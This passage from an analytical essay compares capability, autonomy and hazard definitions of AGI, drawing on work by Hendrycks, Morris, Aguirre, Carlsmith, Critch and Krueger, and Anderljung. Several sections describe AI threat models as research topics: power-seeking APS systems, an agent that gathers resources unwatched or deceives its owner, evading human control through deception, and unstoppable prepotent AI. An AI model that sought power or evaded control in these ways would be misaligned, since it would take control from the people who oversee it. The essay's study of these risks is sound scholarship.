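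Their tasks include solving a maze, noticing that a video shows something physically impossible, and recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. They applied the scheme to OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
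| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are out of date. The project's website, where Hendrycks and colleagues summarise the definition, lists only these two models, and much stronger ones have come out since. The table still illustrates well what researchers mean when they call AI "jagged", since GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but could not store a new memory from one day to the next.

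Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide gaps in a model's abilities. A model that can't form lasting memories can reread a huge amount of text each time it answers, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a false impression of generality. But a user who gets the right answer may not care how the model found it, and the first principle of *Levels of AGI* is to focus on what a system can do, not how it does it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rereading so much text takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on days or weeks of experience. If so, an evaluator could find the memory gap by setting a long enough task, without looking inside the model.

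### When one number misleads

Adding up the scores lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage. It would have full marks in the other nine abilities but a kind of amnesia that made it useless for many jobs.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way to combine the same ten scores. The method converts each score to a fraction *s* between 0 and 1, raises every *s* to a chosen power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power *1/p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. When *p* is one half, weaknesses count for more, and GPT-5 gets 49%. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches 0 if any score is 0. The proposed measure combines the results across a range of values of *p* and gives GPT-5 about 24%.

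The model and its test results were the same in both cases. The difference between 57% and 24% comes entirely from a decision about how far a strength should compensate for a weakness, and we can't settle that decision by experiment.

This objection applies more to the score than to the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues set AGI at 100%, which requires full marks in every ability, so the forgetful system with 90% is not AGI. The average misleads people who use it to judge how close a system is to AGI, or who set the threshold lower. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 100% score as that of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area they test, not just someone with a degree. Most well-educated adults would presumably fall short in some area and so fail to meet the definition, though we don't usually doubt that they have general intelligence.

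They advise publishing a system's whole profile beside its total. Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), is built around profiles. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

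Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions its developers have never seen and having an independent group check the results. A broad sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. Evaluators would then report, for each faculty, what percentage of those adults the system beats. A system below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness, however well it does elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues had no comparable sample, which Burnell and colleagues count as a gap in earlier work.

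Burnell and colleagues also separate what a system *can* do from what it *tends* to do. They list its willingness to take risks and its agreement with human values among its "propensities", which they want researchers to measure separately from its cognitive ability. Two systems could have identical cognitive profiles even if one were cautious and the other reckless. This is the clearest form of the capability definition because it treats recklessness as important but separate from capability.

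Even with profiles, an AI system's results can depend on its "harness", the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. In the test ARC-AGI-3, an agent must work out the aims and rules of unfamiliar environments. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. With a pass mark of 90%, the model would fail in the first harness and pass in the second. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including the harness, although they admit that this is a little like concluding that people become more intelligent when given a calculator.

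Results like these show that a high score is better evidence that a system has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. A system that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. Tests for autonomy and dangerous skills have the same problem, so the problem is no reason to add either to the definition.

### The dangerous system that doesn't qualify

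System B, the program that can only break into hospital computers, would score close to zero on any of these tests, so a government that watched only for AGI would miss it.

Defenders of the capability definition can reply that this result is correct because System B isn't generally intelligent, and that a government worried about hospitals should test for hacking. Morris and colleagues don't treat narrow systems as safe, and expect people to misuse them. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Cyberwarfare AI" separately and point out that such systems could arrive before AGI. Adding a hazard condition to the capability threshold wouldn't help, because System B would still fail on generality.

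I think this reply successfully defends the definition, but it relies on someone running the other tests. Testing for general ability is expensive and attracts a lot of attention, and an organisation that has done it may feel it has dealt with safety.

### The five tests

The capability definition is close to how many people already use the term. Morris and colleagues can place most of the definitions they studied on their grid, with OpenAI's nearest to Exceptional AGI and several academic ones at Competent AGI. System A is the awkward case, because people who imagine AGI as something like a colleague may not want to call a system AGI if it never does anything unless asked.

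Capability-based definitions of AGI vary widely in precision. Legg and Hutter's formula is exact, but nobody can calculate it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to give different scores and leave readers to decide whose judgment is reasonable. Burnell and colleagues' protocol should help assessors agree more closely, but the profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems.

How fruitful the definition is depends on whether systems that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that many abilities of AI systems correlate closely with the amount of computing used to train them, which suggests that an overall level of capability could predict quite a lot about a system. GPT-5's perfect score in mathematics and lack of lasting memory suggest the opposite. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still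 have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects real work.

The definition works well for comparing models and tracking progress over time. Used alone, it is a poor way to detect safety risks, because it misses both System B and System C, the mediocre agent that gathers resources.

A definition based on capability alone has a good chance of adoption among researchers, because people who disagree about the dangers of AI can accept a definition that doesn't mention them. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, both put their names to the ten-ability score. But when Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus responded with a different test. According to the AGI Society, he pointed to ten tasks he had devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, of which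 a system would need to complete at least eight.

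## The case for adding autonomy

People who want autonomy in the definition of AGI often picture it as a worker. An employer can hand a good accountant a year's receipts and come back later for the finished accounts. System A may know more tax law than any accountant, but someone would have to ask it the right questions in the right order and put the answers together. The autonomy definition requires a system to be able to do that work itself.

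### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". It does not specify how autonomous a system must be, or whether "autonomous" refers to what a system can do alone or to what its owners let it do.

OpenAI has not always included this condition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which could describe System A. *Our principles*, by chief executive Sam Altman (2026), repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term. The charter is still on OpenAI's website.

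Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test for a similar concept, "artificial capable intelligence". Testers would give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could turn that into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues liked his emphasis on complicated tasks with many steps, but worried that a test that rewards only profit could encourage systems to make money in ways nobody wants.

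### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants governments to stop companies from building AGI, reads the letters A-G-I as autonomy, generality and intelligence in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as broad scope and the ability to adapt, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. A system is "full" AGI only if it combines all three at or above the level of the best human experts. He admits that no single person is that good at everything. A system that could do any office job as well as an average employee would not qualify, even if it worked alone for a year.

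Aguirre combines the three properties because only humans currently have them all, and because a machine that had them could replace people entirely instead of helping them. He also thinks the worst dangers come from the combination, and that a system lacking any one of the three is easier to manage.

If a general and capable system is passive, people decide whether to act on its output, and Aguirre expects its behaviour to be more predictable. If a capable and autonomous system is narrow, like a self-driving car, it may do its job in surprising ways but won't take up a different job. Aguirre says less about general and autonomous systems that are weak, such as a limited personal assistant. Competent people could presumably stop them.

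Aguirre considers systems with two of the properties riskier than systems with only one, such as an auction bidding bot, and expects them to need a lot of management. He also thinks an expert virology AI should probably face extra scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. That AI would be a version of System B, so he accepts that his definition of AGI doesn't cover every dangerous system.

Although Aguirre chose autonomy partly because of its dangers, his definition doesn't mention harm, so a harmless system could still count as AGI. He proposes making AGI developers strictly liable for damage, but that policy is separate from his definition.

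### Planning and strategic awareness

Joseph Carlsmith also selects properties for their connection with danger. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he argues step by step that AI could permanently disempower humanity, and he begins by specifying the systems he has in mind. He calls them APS systems, after three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
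- Agentic planning: they make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models show, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) compares strategic awareness with "situational awareness", which includes a system knowing that it is an AI and whether it is still in training.

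APS is a different concept from AGI because an APS system needs to excel only at *some* tasks. A system that was brilliant at military planning but could do nothing else might qualify as APS. System A would not qualify because it doesn't carry out plans, and System C would not because it is mediocre at everything.

Carlsmith does not include a tendency to seek power among the three properties that define APS systems. He argues in a later step that it will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. Because power-seeking is not part of the definition, he can give it a rough probability, as he does for the other steps of the argument.

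### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, treat the pursuit of outcomes as part of intelligence. "More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering", an online supplement to the book, divides the work of intelligence into prediction, which is working out what will happen, and steering, which is choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. For example, the chess program Stockfish steers the board towards positions in which it has won.

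Prediction is easier to grade fairly. Suppose a program thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky will be blue and a 20% chance that it will be grey. If its score is simply the probability it gave to the colour that appears, it does best by exaggerating. Reporting 100% blue earns 0.8 on average, while reporting its real view earns only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Using the logarithm of the probability as the score solves this problem. If the program believes the chance of blue is *p* and reports *q*, it expects to score

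*p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)*,

which is highest when *q = p*. Because there is only one sky to check the answers against, good predictors tend to agree with each other as they improve.

Two agents can be equally good at achieving their goals but want different things, like skilled generals on opposite sides of a war. Similarly, testers can measure how well an AI reaches a goal they set, but they can't tell from a high score what goals it would pursue if left alone. This is one reason to keep autonomy distinct from hazard, even for someone who worries about both.

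Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a system could predict at a superhuman level without steering. Predicting the physical world sometimes requires experiments, and a scientist has to change the plan if the magnets turn out to be too weak halfway through building the apparatus. They even count choosing what to think about next as steering. If they are right, System A could not be an expert in everything without some ability to plan.

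But this ability falls well short of what the autonomy definition requires. System A could plan its reasoning for ten minutes, give its answer and stop, without being able to run a project for a month. If every competent mind has to steer, steering is already part of capability, and the autonomy definition adds only that the system must steer for a long time and without human direction. Yudkowsky and Soares, who write that "words are just words," don't insist on their use of "intelligence" in other contexts either.

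### Keeping autonomy separate

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on its own scale, with six levels based on how people and an AI share the work.

| Level of autonomy | How the work is shared | Example | General AI likely to make it practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and hands over small parts | Checking grammar | None needed; narrow AI is enough |
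| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Both set goals and share tasks | Training with a chess program | Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and a person gives guidance | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that acts by itself | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

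The last column contains predictions from 2023. Morris and colleagues describe capability as "unlocking" levels of autonomy without determining which level people choose. They point out that a driving school may still want cars with no automation even when fully self-driving cars are available. System A would be a consultant on this scale, however high its capability score.

They assume that an AI at Level 5, their top level, not only works independently but also acts as people intend without constant oversight and consults them when it should. An agent that worked alone for months while deceiving its owner would not qualify. This has the same drawback as building harm into a definition, since nobody could use "Level 5" to ask how often fully autonomous systems misbehave.

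Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call autonomy a design decision. They imagine an agent that helps someone understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and they keep its model, tools and computer the same while giving the user five different roles. An operator plans the research, and the agent might suggest search terms. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. A consultant gives advice while the agent does the work. An approver supplies passwords and signs off on important actions. An observer can only switch the agent off or read its activity log.

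The agent is equally capable in all five versions. Feng and colleagues also describe an agent that can use only a calculator but processes figures all day without supervision. Autonomy in their sense can therefore vary independently of capability.

This shows that what a system is allowed to do is separate from what it is capable of, but not that the ability to work unattended is separate from capability. The version that waits for approval might finish the research alone if its developers changed one setting.

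Genewein and colleagues say that AGI does not, in theory, have to be agentic. A system with great cognitive ability could be an "oracle" that answers questions and pursues no goals of its own, and Yoshua Bengio has proposed building a similar system. Genewein and colleagues' working definition of AGI has no autonomy condition, but they expect developers to move towards autonomous agents because human oversight is slow and expensive.

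Genewein and colleagues also question how sharply anyone can separate an oracle from an agent. An oracle's answers affect the people who read them, so it is already a limited agent whose only actions are text. Even if it aimed only to predict accurately, it would have an incentive to steer its users toward questions with more predictable answers.

### Three meanings of "autonomy"

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "autonomy", which people use to mean an ability, a permission or a lack of supervision. A trainee surgeon may be able to remove an appendix alone but not be allowed to. If the senior surgeon leaves the room halfway through, the trainee is unsupervised, though neither the trainee's skill nor the hospital's rules have changed.

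Writers on AI often switch between these meanings. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) describes autonomy as an ability to operate without constant human involvement. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the degree to which a system acts without direct human intervention, which depends on what the humans are doing. Aguirre at one point calls systems more autonomous if they act with less input or oversight, but his detailed criteria concern what they are able to do.

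Feng and colleagues adapt a definition of autonomy from robotics, "the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period", to mean how far developers *design* an agent to work without its user. But their proposed test also measures ability. Testers first run the agent with no help. If it fails, they let a user approve or reject its actions, then give advice, and so on, until it passes a chosen threshold. The agent's autonomy level depends on the least help it needed. System C was built to run alone, but it is mediocre, so it would probably need help on hard tasks and get a low level.

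The *A(x)* in the autonomy definition measures ability, which suits a definition better than permission or lack of supervision. If the definition depended on either of those, a system could stop being AGI when a company added an approval button, or become AGI when its supervisor left, without any change in its abilities.

### A short program around System A

System A is not AGI under the autonomy definition because it stops after every answer. But someone could write a short program that gives it a goal and a record of events so far, then prompts it for the next action. The program would carry out that action, perhaps by sending an email or running code, add the result to the record and prompt it again. *AI may pursue goals* describes the same method as a single instruction to keep thinking of and carrying out actions that make a goal more likely.

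Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this possibility in 2012, according to LessWrong's *Tool AI*. Karnofsky favoured "tool" AI, which would show people its recommendations instead of acting on them, and Yudkowsky replied that tools would have many of the same technical and safety problems as agents. Two years later, in *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argued that for many goals the best plan a tool could suggest would be to turn it into an agent.

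The short program supplies persistence, a record and a way to act, but it doesn't make System A's answers more reliable. Aguirre points out that small errors add up over a long task. If a job has 20 steps that must all go right, a worker who gets each one right 97% of the time will finish the job correctly about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). With 100 steps, the figure falls to about 5%. A system could therefore do very well on separate questions and fail at nearly every long project, unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes.

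The program may therefore turn System A into a competent agent or into one that loses track of its task after an hour, and the only way to find out is to try. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, although enthusiasts ran it in loops like this in 2023. Presumably he thought the results weren't good enough.

### The model or the whole system

If the program works but the definition applies to the model alone, System A is still not AGI. Its developer can truthfully say so while selling it to customers who can turn it into AGI with a few dozen lines of code.

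Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by treating an agent as a whole system, including its models, tools and other software. They propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The certificate would lapse if the developer added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment. Applied to AGI, this approach would count System A plus the program as AGI, but not System A alone. This accurately describes what each product can do. But one model could be part of thousands of products, some of them AGI and some not, and its developer might never hear of most of them.

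Aguirre gives defenders of the autonomy definition another answer. In his criteria, a system has strong autonomy if it can do complex tasks with many steps alone or "can easily be made to" do them. It counts as passive only if it would remain very limited "even under modest modification". In symbols, we could replace *A(x)* with

*A\*(x) = the highest value of A(x′) for any modified version x′ that costs no more than c to make*.

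If the short program costs less than *c* and works well, System A is AGI after all.

This closes the loophole, but it also brings the autonomy definition closer to the capability definition. The easier it is to turn capable systems into agents, the fewer systems meet one definition but not the other. Aguirre suspects that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. He mentions limiting a system's ability to plan, or training it to avoid questions about what to do. Such a system would stay outside the autonomy definition only if users couldn't easily undo the restriction.

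Someone also has to choose *c*. Surely a weekend's work by one programmer is a modest modification and retraining the whole model is not, but many modifications fall between the two.

### How it does on the five tests

The autonomy definition suits people who picture AGI as a colleague. It fits less well with how Google DeepMind researchers use the term, or with OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans".

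A definition that includes autonomy could be reasonably exact if everyone agreed to measure a system's ability to work alone. Assessors can set a long task, forbid any help and see whether the system finishes. They would still need to agree on which tasks to set, how much time to give and which modifications to allow. Generality also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for sorting systems into only "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels instead. If autonomy also has five or six levels, people who agree that AGI must be "high" in both could still disagree about which levels count as high.

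The definition is most useful to researchers when they want to know whether a system could take over a whole job. Learning that a system is *not* AGI would be less informative, because it could fail for lack of autonomy, as System A does, or for lack of capability, as System C does. Researchers would learn more from separate scores for autonomy and capability.

The definition is useful for identifying dangers that arise when a capable system pursues a goal for weeks with nobody directing it. It is a poor guide to misuse, such as a poisoner asking System A for advice. Like the capability definition, it also misses Systems B and C.

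OpenAI's charter has given the autonomy definition an early advantage with the public. But if OpenAI used its charter's definition and Google DeepMind used the one from Morris and colleagues, the two companies would disagree about whether an unmodified System A was AGI.

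## The case for defining AGI by the harm it could do

System B can break into hospital computers, and System C gathers money and computing power with nobody watching. Neither counts as AGI under the capability definition or the autonomy definition. Someone who mainly wants "AGI" to serve as a warning may conclude that both definitions measure the wrong thing and that the term should mean a system capable of severe harm.

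### A concept for marking when care is due

The best argument for this view follows Haslanger's method of asking what a concept is for and then choosing the meaning that serves that purpose. It has three premises:

1. People need the concept of AGI mainly to mark the point at which AI calls for special care, such as outside testing or tighter security.
2. A concept with that job should cover the systems that call for special care and leave out the rest.
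3. What makes a system call for special care is the harm it could do.

If all three are true, we should define AGI by the harm it could do. We already define "poison" this way. Arsenic and cyanide are chemically quite different, but the parent of a small child needs one word for all the substances to keep out of reach.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) applies the same method to the concept of AI safety. If policymakers neglect work that would reduce harm because it falls outside their idea of "AI safety", that is a practical reason to change the idea. A similar worry applies to "AGI". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that this and similar terms imply that we should worry mostly about human-like or very general systems. A government that organised its precautions around the word might pay too little attention to System B.

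The first premise is the weakest. Investors use "AGI" to talk about a commercial opportunity, and many researchers use it for a scientific goal. Aguilera Briones (2026) also notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that research on the behavior and risks of AI systems can go ahead without the label. People who want a word for dangerous AI could therefore invent a new one, as several people already have.

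### Prepotent AI and transformative AI

Critch and Krueger introduced the term "prepotent AI" in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which examines how AI research could reduce the risk of human extinction. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that is "at least as impactful as humanity" and "unstoppable to humanity". The impact must at least match that of everything people have done to the planet so far, including farming and industry. "Unstoppable" means that no group of people alive at the time could halt or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try, and redirecting the change doesn't count as stopping it.

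Critch and Krueger chose not to start from AGI or superintelligence because they thought a system could become prepotent without being intelligent in every way. It might do science and engineering better than all the world's experts together, or copy itself and use up resources too fast for people to respond, or manipulate whole nations into giving up control of their resources. They compare the copying case to a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent animal just by getting past its immune system.

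An unstoppable change could in principle be a good one. Critch and Krueger therefore use a narrower term, "misaligned prepotent AI", for systems whose deployment would make human survival impossible. They argue that we should expect most prepotent systems to fit this term unless developers take great care, because people need particular air, water, food and temperatures that machines do not. They also think the chance of survival depends on how much effort researchers put into safety.

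Prepotence is a carefully designed hazard concept because its definition includes loss of control but leaves open whether extinction would follow. It also sets such a high bar that System B would not be prepotent even if it shut down every hospital in a country. System C would be prepotent only if nobody could stop it from gathering resources and the effects rivalled those of the industrial revolution.

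"Transformative AI" is an older and broader term. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it fits any of three descriptions:

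- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of total wages, without help and at a similar cost.
- It is itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main cause of such a transition.

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI is based on the size of its impact, whether good or bad. An AI that ended most disease and hurt nobody could be transformative. He also meant the term to be looser than AGI, so a system that could only read papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments might qualify if it sped up science enough.

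Critch and Krueger treat prepotent AI as transformative AI that people can't stop, and misaligned prepotent AI is a narrower category still. Showing that a system is transformative doesn't establish whether people could control it or whether it would do harm, but showing that it is misaligned and prepotent answers both questions.

Karnofsky's short definition depends on what an AI brings about, so nobody could be sure that a system met it until the transition was under way. His longer definition refers mostly to what systems can do, which is easier to judge beforehand. He acknowledges that a system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

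### How "frontier AI" moved away from danger

"Frontier AI" is one term that people have tried to define by hazard. According to Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), news reports, quite a few of them Chinese, were using the phrase by 2018, usually to mean little more than cutting-edge research.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) defines frontier AI as very powerful foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities are helping a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, spreading persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, causing catastrophic harm by hacking, and evading human control through deception.

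This has the same structure as a definition of AGI that requires both capability and hazard. System B would not be frontier AI because it is narrow, and Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws would suit such systems better. A foundation model that somebody could adapt into System B would count as frontier AI.

The British government used almost the same wording that September, when it explained why it had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had already founded the Frontier Model Forum in July and described frontier models as large models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. In November, governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park issued a joint declaration that also compared models with the most advanced of the day, although it mentioned some potentially harmful narrow systems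 too.

Later statutes in Europe and the United States relied largely on the amount of computing used to train a model, but their purpose had not changed much. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, explains that policymakers use the term "frontier AI" to pick out the few models that might do exceptional harm, such as killing large numbers of people or causing a billion dollars' worth of damage. Other writers still prefer capability as the test. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* describes them as "the most advanced AI models ever created", and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed computing threshold.

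Anderljung and colleagues recognized that their definition requires someone to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before deciding whether the rules apply to it. Some of them preferred to define frontier AI as work that advances broad capabilities. If the rules cover training, a developer also needs to know before the model exists whether they apply. The paper suggested, as one option, a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which would have cost roughly $100 million or more at 2023 prices. A developer can plan how many operations to use but can't be certain what the finished model will be able to do.

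The category thus still existed because of danger, but policymakers decided what belonged in it using something easier to measure. That measure can miss dangerous systems. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* warns that models behind the frontier may be dangerous too. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a competitor releases a better model.

Helfrich (2024) argues in *The harms of terminology* that "frontier AI" is a harmful term and that we should reject it. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), published on Schneier on Security, objects to the metaphor because Americans have used the idea of a frontier to justify imperialism and exploitation. Jack Stilgoe, who took part in events around the UK summit, complained that the government had let industry set the agenda and that the risks under discussion were "mostly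 imaginary". Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, in *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, contrast the grand language of such initiatives with their results, mostly voluntary commitments and non-binding codes.

Stilgoe wanted more attention to matters such as policing, workers' rights and privacy. His complaint would also apply to a definition of AGI based on catastrophe, but only to its choice of harms. Someone who shared his priorities could define AGI by different harms.

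### A circular argument

If AGI is dangerous by definition, it becomes suspiciously easy to argue that AI companies are doing something dangerous:

1. Laboratories are building AGI.
2. AGI is dangerous.
3. Therefore, laboratories are building something dangerous.

People have good reason to accept the first line if "AGI" means a highly capable system. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, notes that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. But its main definition of AGI concerns how well systems do economically valuable work and doesn't mention harm. The second line is certain only if "AGI" means something capable of severe harm. The argument therefore changes the meaning of "AGI" halfway through, a mistake philosophers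 call equivocation.

| Meaning of "AGI" | "Laboratories are building AGI" | "AGI is dangerous" | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability in both lines | Well supported | Needs evidence | Yes, if the evidence is good |
| Hazard in both lines | Needs evidence | True by definition | Yes, if the evidence is good |
| Capability, then hazard | Well supported | True by definition | No |

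The conclusion may be true, but the definition is not evidence for it. Whichever meaning we consistently use, somebody has to show that the systems companies are building could do severe harm.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson explained in 1938 why people can miss a change like this. A persuasive definition, as he called it, gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force. In his example, someone defends a friend with little education by saying that the true meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity. Listeners already admire culture, so if they accept the definition, they will start to admire the friend. Stevenson noticed that the words "real" and "true" often introduce such definitions.

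Someone who says that "real AGI" is AI capable of catastrophe may be doing the same thing, since many people are already afraid of AGI. A company could do the opposite by saying that real AGI benefits everyone. Either could do this honestly, as Haslanger does when she announces her new definitions and gives her reasons, so that readers can decide whether to accept them. The danger is that an audience will accept a new meaning without noticing and then apply it to claims made using the old one.

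Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that "intelligence" changes meaning between the two premises of a standard argument that AI could end humanity, so the argument fails. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The first concerns *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and the second concerns *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal.

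Müller and Cannon then try using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, the premise about goals becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and a being with far greater general intelligence should be able to do the same. If it means only instrumental intelligence, the premise about control becomes doubtful, because a program that plays brilliant Go knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, the program would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system capable of those thoughts could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

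Being able to reflect on a harmful goal doesn't remove the risk, because a system might still keep the goal, as people sometimes do. Müller and Cannon reply that people do revise their goals and act on the new ones, but this shows only that a superintelligent system might give up a harmful goal, not that it would.

Neither of their two senses of "intelligence" includes harm, so the argument they criticise isn't the circular one above. *AI Survival Stories* analyses an argument that also avoids this circularity. The first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Because neither "AI" nor "powerful" means "destructive", readers can accept the first premise and still ask for evidence of the second.

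### Will anything meet the definition?

Defenders of the hazard definition can reply that defining something doesn't settle whether it exists. Murder is unlawful by definition, but a jury still has to decide whether a particular killing was murder. Similarly, if AGI is dangerous by definition, we can still ask whether companies will build anything that meets the definition.

This reply is correct, and it shows that a hazard definition doesn't have to lead to a circular argument. But it makes forecasts harder to understand. Let *C* mean that someone builds a system above the capability threshold by a certain date, and let *D* mean that the system could do severe harm. If AGI requires both, then

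*P(AGI) = P(C) × P(D given C)*.

Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance of a highly capable system, but only a 20% chance that it would be able to do severe harm. Another thinks there is a 20% chance of the system and a 90% chance that it would be able to do severe harm. If the definition of AGI requires both, each would report an 18% chance of AGI, although they disagree about both probabilities. The first has good reason to prepare for large job losses, and the second has much less. If AGI were defined by capability alone, they would report 90% and 20%, and could discuss danger separately.

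Sarma and colleagues conclude that different definitions already cause some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Combining capability and danger in one forecast would probably add to that disagreement.

### Testing for a catastrophe

One practical objection to the hazard definition is that letting a system try to start a pandemic is not a safe way to test whether it could.

Evaluators can often test for a dangerous ability without causing the harm it makes possible. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery program to search for the most toxic molecules possible. It identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. The researchers learned a lot about the program's hazard without harming anyone, though turning a listed molecule into a weapon would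 take further work.

Such tests would be much less useful for prepotence, because no laboratory can reproduce all of humanity trying to stop a system. In one of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, people deploy a prepotent system without recognising that it is prepotent.

Anderljung and colleagues deal with the uncertainty by using the word "could", which can refer either to an ability or to a possibility that has not been ruled out. A hammer could break a window because it is heavy and hard enough, while a locked suitcase could contain a bomb because nobody has looked inside. The *H(x)* in the hazard definition concerns ability, but Anderljung and colleagues also include models that might have dangerous abilities nobody has confirmed. They did not think the models available in 2023 had sufficiently dangerous abilities, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

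Counting a model as frontier AI because it might be dangerous is sensible as a precaution, since safeguards need to be in place before anyone knows whether the danger is real. But it is a strange way to define a kind of technology. A model could stop being frontier AI simply because evaluators had finished testing it and found nothing dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues propose something similar, that regulators might label a model "no severe risk" after perhaps 12 months of monitoring.

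### "Safe AGI" and better defences

Another objection is that the hazard definition makes "safe AGI" a contradiction. It does if "safe" means harmless, but not if it means that the risk is low. Dynamite is hazardous, for example, but a quarry can store it with little risk.

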